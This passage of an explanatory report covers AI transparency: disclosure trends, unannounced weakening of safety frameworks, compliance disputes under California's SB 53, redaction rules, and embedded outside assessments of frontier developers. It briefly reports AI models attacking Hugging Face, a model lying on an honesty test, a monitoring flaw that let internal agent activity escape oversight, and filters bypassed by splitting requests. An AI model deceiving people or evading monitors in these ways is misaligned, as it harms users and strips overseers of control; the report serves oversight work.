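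Comparing a company's answers on the same indicator across years gives clearer evidence of a decline. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the units of text a model processes). Neither company disclosed this for its 2025 model. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM.

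### Companies that sell to businesses

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 in 2025. The seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that focus on consumers averaged 22.5. This fits business customers' greater demand for such information.

All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, which tends to raise the score. But Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own and averaged only 36, so that can't explain the whole gap. The small number of companies is a bigger problem. Amazon sells mainly to businesses and scored two points lower than Google, so the pattern depends on IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, none of which is among the best-known frontier developers.

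### What is known since the 2025 edition

The team announced the third edition on 9 December 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The latest scores therefore apply to models that were current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. They can't show whether disclosure improved after SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

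Researchers have since published narrower audits. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) covers what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about their models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. People or software can monitor this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to the audit, OpenAI was the first developer to report, in a standard system card, how much a monitor gains from reading it. OpenAI later reported a notable decline in how well monitoring works on GPT-6 Astra.

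Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published results on the subject too, but Anthropic defines and measures some of the concepts differently, so readers can't easily compare its models with the others. The audit's scores are also fairly subjective, because two of its authors assigned them on a scale of 1 to 5 and had defined only the lowest and highest scores.

### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

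An index like this one records whether a company has published a safety framework or its risk thresholds, but not whether the company later changes the text without telling anyone. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to measure these unannounced changes. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and followed 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven of the developers.

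In this study, a commitment is any statement in which a developer undertakes to do something, whether it "must" or only "may" do it. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose or what happens as a result. Rewording a sentence without changing its force does not count.

For each material change, Zhu looked at the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. The question was whether someone who read only that account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. There were three possible results:

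- **Announced:** Meta's changelog said that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."
- **Partially announced:** Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not that reviews would be less frequent.
- **Silent:** OpenAI had promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. The new version contained only an optional clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the 12 items in the changelog mentioned the difference.

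The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account fails to identify. The strict form treats a partial announcement as a failure, and the lenient form doesn't:

Strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) / all material changes

Lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

### A worked example

Zhu traced 61 commitments from version 3.0 to version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Of these, 56 stayed the same, four became weaker and one was new. Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, and it shows all five material changes.

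Zhu then read only the changelog and a short entry in the policy's version history, without the redline. Three of the changes were clear from the two texts together. The changelog included a fourth, to how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its risk reports, but not its direction. The fifth, a change to the comparison used to decide whether a risk report must cover an internal model, did not appear in either text.

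The strict rate without the redline is (1 + 1) / 5, or 40%, and the lenient rate is 1 / 5, or 20%.

A redline shows every edit, but readers still have to work out which ones matter. Six of the 15 marked passages in this redline were editorial changes, such as a new date or version number. For two of the five material changes, Anthropic didn't say anywhere whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker.

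### Results for the larger revisions

Zhu left that small revision out of the main results. Developers published some account of eight of the 12 main revisions. The other four were by xAI, which published no account of them, so there is no rate for xAI.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
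| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| **All eight** | **392** | **140** | **134** | **118** | **64%** | **30%** |

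A long account of a revision can still leave out some of the changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and explained in detail why the company had given up its promise to pause unilaterally, but it omitted that Anthropic had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, which was the largest.

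Zhu found nine cases in which developers replaced a file without giving it a new version number, including two with material changes. Two people could therefore download what looks like the same version of a framework and get different promises.

Across all 12 revisions, developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 75% of these, they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research used to refer to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020 to 2024 rates. It now refers only to "historical rates", which is harder to test, although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

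The 75% figure can make the frameworks' decline look steeper than it was, because it leaves out 173 new commitments. When these are included, 48% of changes weakened or removed a commitment. Not all new commitments are valuable, since some may be worded only as things a company "may" do, but a framework can lose many old commitments and still cover more than it did before. Meta's revision added 57 commitments. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another. Excluding these mixed cases lowers the 75% to 70%.

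Developers failed to announce 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones under the strict test. The figures were 33% and 30% under the lenient test, and that difference could easily be due to chance. So developers left out both kinds of change completely at about the same rate, but they were more often vague about weakened commitments. Zhu does not claim that they intended to mislead anyone. People who write changelogs may be more eager to describe what they have added.

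SB 53's duty to justify material changes doesn't seem to have solved the problem. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to show what the law did. A company can give a good reason for a revision without listing what it changed. Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction.

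### How reliable the study is

Anthropic's Claude, a language model, helped make the first coding decisions for all 710 commitments. Zhu then checked 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after examining a sample of 45, which led to one correction. No one else coded the documents independently. Zhu also wrote the coding rules, held the hypothesis and made the final decisions.

The lenient rate proved sensitive to later checks. Zhu had the same model repeat the first stage three times, then re-examined the 249 decisions on which the runs disagreed. This review lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. It revised 125 decisions about whether a developer had announced a change, 84 of them from silent to partially announced. Those 84 revisions lowered only the lenient rate, because the strict rate counts both categories as failures.

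Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu on whether changes were announced, partially announced or silent was 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Almost all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. The models agreed with Zhu 94% of the time on whether a change was silent. The strict rate in this sample was 52% and 55% according to the two models and 58% according to Zhu.

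The finding that developers don't clearly announce most material changes therefore seems fairly reliable, but the 30% figure is less certain because the review changed it so much. A second human coder would be the best check. A model from a company outside the study would also help, since Anthropic's own frameworks supplied 165 of the 392 changes. Zhu published the data and coding rules, so other researchers can repeat the work.

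### Scoring what the frameworks promise

A developer could announce every change to its framework and still promise very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the promises of 12 developers against 65 criteria. Zhu calls this the most thorough assessment to date.

A score like this applies to one version of a document. Anyone who scored Anthropic's version 2.2 would have to start again after the 86 material changes in version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues listed the changes two developers made to their frameworks during the study. They pointed out that, without changelogs, outsiders can't tell whether a company is adapting its framework or weakening it.

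A high score would not show that a developer follows its framework, because the developer could write an excellent plan for testing models and then ignore it before the next launch.

### Whether companies kept earlier promises

Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to protect model weights from theft. A 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, as summarised by Wan and colleagues, found that by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 had published nothing about how they were keeping that commitment. Of all the commitments, it had the least public evidence of compliance.

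By late 2025, 8 of the 13 companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index disclosed such measures, partly because the index had prompted some of them to publish more. The two sets of companies differ, so the figures don't measure progress directly. They also measure only disclosure, and a company can guard its weights well without saying so, or describe good security that it doesn't have. *Silent Updates* (2026), a scorecard of what developers disclose about their models, likewise cautions that a low score is "not evidence of misconduct or deceptive intent".

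Outsiders can check compliance more directly when a company publishes both a precise limit and its test results. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. Gallagher reports this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stronger rules. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. According to Zhu, xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general criterion in June 2026.

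Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, Google first said that the existing ones still applied, and later that it had carried out additional ones. If that is accurate, Google may have kept its promise, but nobody outside the company could confirm this without the results.

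### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but couldn't rule it out, so it was "activating the associated safeguards".

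OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against misalignment for models with High cybersecurity capability, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release.

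OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". It had said in the system card that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has High cybersecurity capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

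The two interpretations lead to different results only for a model that has High cybersecurity capability but lacks long-range autonomy. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as such a model. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz also found the language clear. If they are right, OpenAI needed the safeguards whatever it concluded about autonomy.

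Even if OpenAI's interpretation is right, its compliance depends on the model's long-range autonomy, which the company acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure. It relied instead on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project argued that these couldn't settle the question, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already ranked first in tests of how well AI completes tasks on its own.

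OpenAI disclosed its position, and without the system card the Midas Project would have had much less information to work with. The dispute is about whether the claim on autonomy was accurate and whether the framework allowed the release. OpenAI could get full marks on a checklist of published information with both questions still unresolved.

California's Attorney General would have a difficult case to prove. The state would have to persuade a court that the framework required the safeguards for every model with High cybersecurity capability, and show that OpenAI hadn't used them. If the court accepted OpenAI's interpretation, the state would also have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote the framework and would also have designed many of the tests used as evidence.

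OpenAI could have avoided the argument by wording one sentence of its framework more clearly. It could have promised the safeguards for every model with High cybersecurity capability, which would have made releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without them a clear violation. Or it could have limited the promise to models that also had long-range autonomy, and named the test it would use. SB 53 would have allowed either version, and OpenAI could have revised its framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the potential violation was "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

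The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public ruling or penalty over the release seems to have followed. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, experts again questioned whether the company had properly introduced its misalignment safeguards, this time for models it uses internally on a large scale.

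## What companies keep confidential, and on what grounds

AI developers withhold much more information than they release. The withheld material includes test questions, training data and internal assessments. In documents that California's SB 53 requires, developers may redact passages that would help a competitor or an attacker, but not passages that would only embarrass the company.

### Reasons for withholding information

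The table sorts withheld information by the harm that publishing it could do.

| Possible harm | Typical information | Does SB 53 accept this ground? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a trade secret | Mix of training data, training methods, exact computing power | Yes |
| Misuse by attackers | A model's advice on making a weapon, ways past a filter | Yes, as a matter of public safety, cybersecurity or national security |
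| Spoiling a test | Questions and answers | Not by name, though another ground may apply |
| Breach of contract | A supplier's data, the terms of a licence | Generally only if another ground applies |
| Breach of privacy | Users' conversations, names of people who took part in a test | Yes, if a federal or state law forbids publication |
| Embarrassment or legal exposure | Poor results, broken promises, small safety teams | No |

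A developer can keep its test questions out of future training data by publishing only the score, the type of question and a few examples it no longer uses. Regulators also need to keep their questions secret when they test a company's model. Under 2026 EU rules published on EUR-Lex, the European Commission can make a developer switch off logging of the Commission's access during an evaluation, so that the developer can't collect the questions from its logs.

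SB 53 has no general exception for private contracts, so a developer that has promised a data supplier confidentiality needs another ground for a redaction. A contract with a federal agency does override the law if the two strictly conflict. Martinez, writing for the American University Business Law Review, points out that developers often use other companies' confidential information under non-disclosure agreements, and that the right to redact covers only published documents, not filings to the state. This may be a small problem in practice, because developers write those filings themselves and can usually leave out a partner's details.

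Companies can cite one of the accepted grounds to withhold information that is actually just embarrassing. For example, a developer that promised evaluators 20 days but gave them 12 might call its testing schedule a trade secret. It helps to ask who could use the information, and for what. Knowing that evaluators had 12 days would be of little use to a competitor, but it could be very useful to a critic or the Attorney General.

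### What counts as a trade secret

SB 53 doesn't define "trade secret," so a court would probably borrow the definition from existing law. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction, breaks the federal definition into three parts. The information must be secret, its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because it is secret. *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets nearly the same test.

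A trade secret must be unknown to people who could profit from it. In 2016 Congress replaced "the public" in the federal definition with "another person who can obtain economic value" from the information, according to the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021). A training method that every leading developer already uses isn't a trade secret, even if the public has never heard of it. Competitors are also allowed to work out a secret for themselves or reverse-engineer a product they obtained lawfully.

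**Total training compute.** The exact number of operations used to train a model has some value to a competitor, who could compare it with the model's abilities to see how efficient the developer's methods are. But competitors can often estimate it. Suppose a company trained a model for 90 days on 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and ran them at 40% of their top speed. The total is about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. A competitor who knew everything except the 40%, and guessed between 30% and 50%, would be within 25% of the right total.

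The exact number of computing operations used to train a model could qualify as a trade secret, but a rough figure probably couldn't. A developer that acknowledges that SB 53 covers its model has already revealed that training took more than 10^26 operations.

A developer that keeps a model's score on a biological-risk test secret would struggle to show that a competitor could profit from it. Knowing that a model scored 0.81 on a virology task doesn't help anyone build a better model. Hiding a bad score mostly protects the developer from the reaction of customers and regulators, which is closer to avoiding embarrassment than to protecting a competitive advantage. Developers have a stronger case for keeping the test's questions confidential, along with the techniques that drew out the model's full ability, because another company would have to spend money to develop its own.

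The case for keeping **the number of safety staff** confidential is the weakest of the three. Outsiders can get a rough count from LinkedIn, as Corporate Europe Observatory did for JTC 21's members, and a competitor would gain little from the exact figure. A company doesn't need trade-secret law to withhold the number, because SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose it.

### How redaction works under SB 53

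A developer may redact information when "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. In the published version, it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

The five-year rule preserves evidence for a later investigation. But the developer doesn't have to send the full text to the state, and nobody has to approve a redaction before publication. The law also gives readers no procedure for challenging a redaction. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to publish a compliant document, but would first need a reason to suspect that a redaction was unnecessary.

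Filings to the state get broader protection because they are exempt from public-records requests, as are reports from whistleblowers. The California Legislature reasoned that releasing the information might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption covers the whole report, including parts that would be embarrassing but not dangerous to release. Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need to know may read the reports on companies' internal use of their models.

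### One test result in three versions

Suppose a large developer has tested whether its new model could help someone produce a virus. The developer, the results and the wording are all invented. A full account might read:

> We gave 40 people with basic biology training two days to plan the production of Virus A. The 20 who used our model, with its filters switched off, completed an average of 11 of the 16 steps. The 20 who used only the internet completed 6. Our threshold for extra safeguards is 10 steps. We then added new filters, and testers got past them in 12 of 300 attempts, each time by splitting the request across several conversations.

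The developer could redact two details and justify each removal:

> We gave 40 people with basic biology training two days to plan the production of [name of virus removed: public safety]. The 20 who used our model, with its filters switched off, completed an average of 11 of the 16 steps, compared with 6 for the 20 who used only the internet. Our threshold for extra safeguards is 10 steps, so we added new filters. Testers got past them in 12 of 300 attempts, each time by [method removed: public safety, because we have not yet fixed this weakness].

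Or it could write an evasive summary:

> We tested the model extensively for biological risks, with expert input. It showed useful knowledge in some areas. We have added robust safeguards and are confident the model is suitable for release.

| What a reader wants to know | Full version | Justified redaction | Evasive summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did the model help? | 5 more steps out of 16 | 5 more steps out of 16 | Unclear |
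| Did it cross the threshold? | Yes, by one step | Yes, by one step | Unclear |
| How often did the filters fail? | 4% of attempts | 4% of attempts | Unclear |
| Which virus, and how did testers beat the filters? | Stated | Removed | Missing |
| Is anything missing, and why? | Nothing important | Two details, with reasons | No indication |

The redacted version keeps almost everything a critic needs and removes the details most useful to an attacker. The evasive summary is much less informative, yet it looks complete because it has no visible gaps. A developer that publishes the summary hasn't redacted anything, so it has nothing to describe or justify, and the five-year rule doesn't apply. SB 53 therefore has stricter rules for a developer that blacks out one line of a detailed report than for one that never writes the detail down.

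The evasive summary might still break the law, because SB 53 requires a summary of the results and "useful knowledge in some areas" barely qualifies. The Attorney General could also argue that calling the safeguards robust without mentioning that they had failed 12 times was misleading. No court appears to have decided how much detail such a summary needs.

A developer could also redact too much, for example by removing the scores of 11 and 6 as trade secrets. That justification would be weak, since a competitor couldn't do much with either number. But readers would at least know that the developer had withheld the scores, and could ask why.

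### Confidentiality in the EU

Margoni and King (2026) describe Article 53 of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models, as a tiered transparency system, with different documents for different readers. The Code of Practice adds detail for the companies that sign it.

| Recipient | AI Act | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Technical documentation on request, including trade secrets | The same documentation, plus unredacted safety frameworks and model reports for the riskiest models |
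| Companies that build on the model | Information they need to use it in their products, with protection for trade secrets | Delivery within 14 days, unless there is a good reason for delay |
| The public | A summary of the training content | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |

A developer can't withhold required documentation from the AI Office by calling it a trade secret. The documentation must include the computing power used for training, for example, which California's public reports can leave out. In return, Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, except in the cases covered by Article 5 of the trade-secrets directive, such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

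The Code lets a signatory remove sensitive commercial information from its public summaries, along with details that would make its safeguards less effective if published. "Sensitive commercial information" is a looser term than "trade secret", and the Code doesn't require the company to mark or explain each removal. A reader in Europe may therefore know less about what was removed than a reader in California.

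Signatories must also keep their technical documentation for at least ten years after a model's release, twice as long as California requires for redacted passages. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Code recommends publishing this documentation but doesn't require it.

The public summary of training content is deliberately general. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, Compliance, and Confidentiality* explains that a developer can name broad types of source, such as licensed books or social media posts, without listing every title or web address. In its template, the Commission does ask larger companies to name the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. A newspaper might therefore find its website in the summary, but a freelance illustrator with a small site probably wouldn't.

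California exempts whole filings from public-records requests, but the AI Act has no equally explicit exemption. People can request documents under the EU's general law on access to documents, and the Commission can withhold them to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission's refusal to release JTC 21's minutes suggests it would read the commercial exception broadly.

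### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

A lawsuit in California may decide how much information a US state can require AI companies to publish. AB 2013, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. Unlike SB 53, the law has no rule allowing redactions.

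xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. It argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Forcing it to reveal trade secrets, it said, would take its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It also claimed that the law violated its right to free speech and was too vague. The next day it posted a short disclosure that it said contained no trade secrets.

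On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law for xAI while the case continued, because the company had not described its claimed secrets specifically enough. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI conceded in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use", and never alleged that its own data or cleaning methods were distinctive. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret in principle, so more specific evidence could strengthen xAI's case.

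The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they inform people who are choosing between products, so California had to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. Bernal still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but that wasn't enough to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the main parts of the decision.

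xAI took the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, which heard arguments on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information ends, a reasonable question about a law whose 12 topics are a minimum. As Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports, the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the rest of the case until it does, and companies must still comply with AB 2013 in the meantime.

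Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI on its free-speech argument could threaten SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. SB 53 has some protection against the property claim because it lets developers redact trade secrets. Redaction helps less against the free-speech claim, because the state still forces the company to publish a document.

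In November the same court let California require companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions, but temporarily blocked rules on reporting indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The comparison with AI laws is loose, but AB 2013 mostly requires companies to disclose facts about data they have already used, while SB 53 requires them to report assessments of what might go wrong. If the judges object mainly to compelled predictions, SB 53 could be more vulnerable than AB 2013, which xAI is challenging.

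OpenAI and Anthropic posted their AB 2013 summaries without suing. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that if the Attorney General accepts these general descriptions, xAI will find it much harder to show that compliance would expose valuable secrets. But if such descriptions are enough to comply, the law doesn't reveal much. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material and information from users, and says the company began collecting data around 2018. An artist can't tell from the summary whether OpenAI used a particular drawing.

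### How strong the case for secrecy is

The best argument for secrecy is that publication is permanent and may help competitors much more than the public. Suppose a developer spends $50 million on trial runs to find the best mixture of code, books and scientific papers for training. If it publishes the mixture, competitors get the result for free, while most customers wouldn't know how to use it. Developers would then have less reason to pay for such research.

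Small disclosures can also help competitors. In its appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its data sources could show competitors what to collect. Someone who knows a model's size, its training time and the share of code in its data can infer more than any one of those facts reveals. Charnock and colleagues note that figures on internal computing power could alert competitors to a new training run well before the model's release. And a company that has described an unfixed weakness in its safeguards can't take that information back from attackers who have read it.

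These reasons justify keeping training methods and unfixed weaknesses confidential, but not how a model scored, how long outsiders tested it or whether the company kept its promises. Competitors can't use those facts to train a better model, but customers and regulators may need them.

Some confidentiality also leaves the public less informed than the competitors it is meant to guard against. xAI conceded that many companies' datasets overlap, and researchers often move between developers. They may not take trade secrets with them, but general skills and experience aren't trade secrets, and California does not enforce most agreements that would stop someone from joining a competitor.

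Several developers have published information that others treat as sensitive. Meta said in 2024 that it used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, and IBM disclosed what its model cost to build. OpenAI said its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models. Anthropic reported that staff using Claude Mythos Preview were on average four times as productive, and it published detailed test results for the model while keeping it from general release.

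Nobody seems to have shown that these disclosures did serious harm, but they are weaker evidence that disclosure is safe than they appear, because companies choose what to publish and probably choose the facts least likely to harm them. Meta released Llama's weights publicly, so it had less to protect, and IBM is not a leading frontier developer. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it used, which might mean it had found a drawback to doing so.

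Outsiders have sometimes found serious problems because a dataset was open. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* describes how researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind one of the first popular image generators. They could examine the dataset because its makers had published links to the images. A general summary wouldn't have revealed the material, but knowing the dataset's name would have let people identify which models to worry about.

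Companies can also publish some sensitive facts later or in a less precise form. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies first tell auditors and regulators how an internal model relates to public ones, then publish the information after a short delay. A developer could likewise wait to describe a weakness in a filter until it had fixed it. It could also report computing power relative to an earlier month. If it set January's internal use at 100 and reported 180 for June, readers would know that use had grown by 80% without learning how many chips the company had.

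## How outsiders check what is not published

A company can show confidential information to outsiders who agree not to disclose it, and let them publish a conclusion. Shareholders, for example, read a financial auditor's opinion on a company's accounts without seeing the invoices behind it. In 2026, frontier developers began to offer outsiders similar access to their internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows it to evaluators, who publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

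Readers can't check unpublished evidence themselves, so they have to judge whether the terms of access let evaluators see enough of it and freely report what they found.

### Levels of access

| Who | What they can see | What they can verify | What they can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Released models and published documents | How a released model behaves, and whether the documents agree with one another | Anything |
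| Accredited researcher | Selected data or models in a secure setting | The answer to an approved research question | Results, once staff have screened them for secrets |
| Contracted evaluator | Usually an unreleased model, through a connection for sending prompts and receiving answers | What the model does in tests | Whatever the contract allows |
| Embedded assessor | Internal systems, staff and documents within an agreed scope | Whether safeguards work in practice | Conclusions, and any evidence the company doesn't redact |
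| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Whether the company complies with the law | Little about secrets, but it can seek penalties |

Almost no schemes give accredited outsiders access to frontier models. Researchers who study sensitive health data often work in secure environments, and the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms. The AI Act gives researchers no similar right. SAFA reportedly plans to accredit auditors, but it hasn't launched.

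Most outside testing so far has been contract work on models that were nearly ready for release. OpenAI has supported outside labs in testing early versions of its models since GPT-4. The labs examined GPT-5's ability to deceive people, carry out cyberattacks and plan laboratory work, among other things.

Tests on a nearly finished model reveal little about how its developer has been using it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by prompting the model. Apollo, which studies whether models work against their developers, thinks such tests could not have caught the problems behind the attack on Hugging Face.

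A regulator has more legal power than an evaluator but may see less. The EU's AI Office can demand technical documentation that includes trade secrets, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services gets only summaries of how developers assess their internal models. The evaluator METR, which had people working at Anthropic this autumn, probably knew far more about the company's internal models than the state did.

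### An embedded assessment from start to finish

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) sets out how such assessments could work. It draws on banking, nuclear power and other industries that already have on-site inspections, and on two early assessments of AI companies.

The company and the evaluators first agree on a scope. Charnock and colleagues propose starting with the monitoring of AI agents that work inside the company, the security controls that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models. In March 2026 METR tried out an evaluation of monitoring at Anthropic, where a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring system.

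The evaluators then need access to systems, employees and documents. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving them the same access as employees who do similar work, with a stated reason for every refusal. In METR's pilot, the evaluator found that changing a single setting made the monitoring system misclassify an internal agent's activity, so the activity would probably escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. The evaluator also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored when other agents had started them.

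Less access makes the work slower and the conclusions weaker. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI in the summer, they planned to spend two days on site and stayed for six. They had to review about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

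Evaluators have to protect what they learn. The company can have them work on its computers, record their activity and check any material they want to take away. This can be safer than remote testing, where the company may have to send out login details that attackers could steal. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to publicly available models, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. A contract can also make evaluators wait before joining a competitor. Certain senior US bank examiners can't take paid work from a bank they supervised until a year after leaving their agency.

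No contract can guarantee secrecy. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could also demand an AI evaluator's notes. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators promise to tell the company about any such demand, unless the law forbids it, and to ask the court to keep the material confidential.

When the evaluators find a problem, a named senior employee should be responsible for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to the government if nobody in the company dealt with them. The company would also publish a plan listing the recommendations it intends to adopt.

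Before publication, the company reviews the draft for secrets. Charnock and colleagues would give it a narrow right to redact, while the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also want a detailed report at least every quarter, with the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the company hasn't addressed.

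A contract with outside evaluators could let a company withdraw before the findings are published. That would make companies more willing to take part, but it would also let them cancel an embarrassing report. Evaluators would at least need the right to announce that the company had withdrawn.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise soon afterwards. Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

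| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
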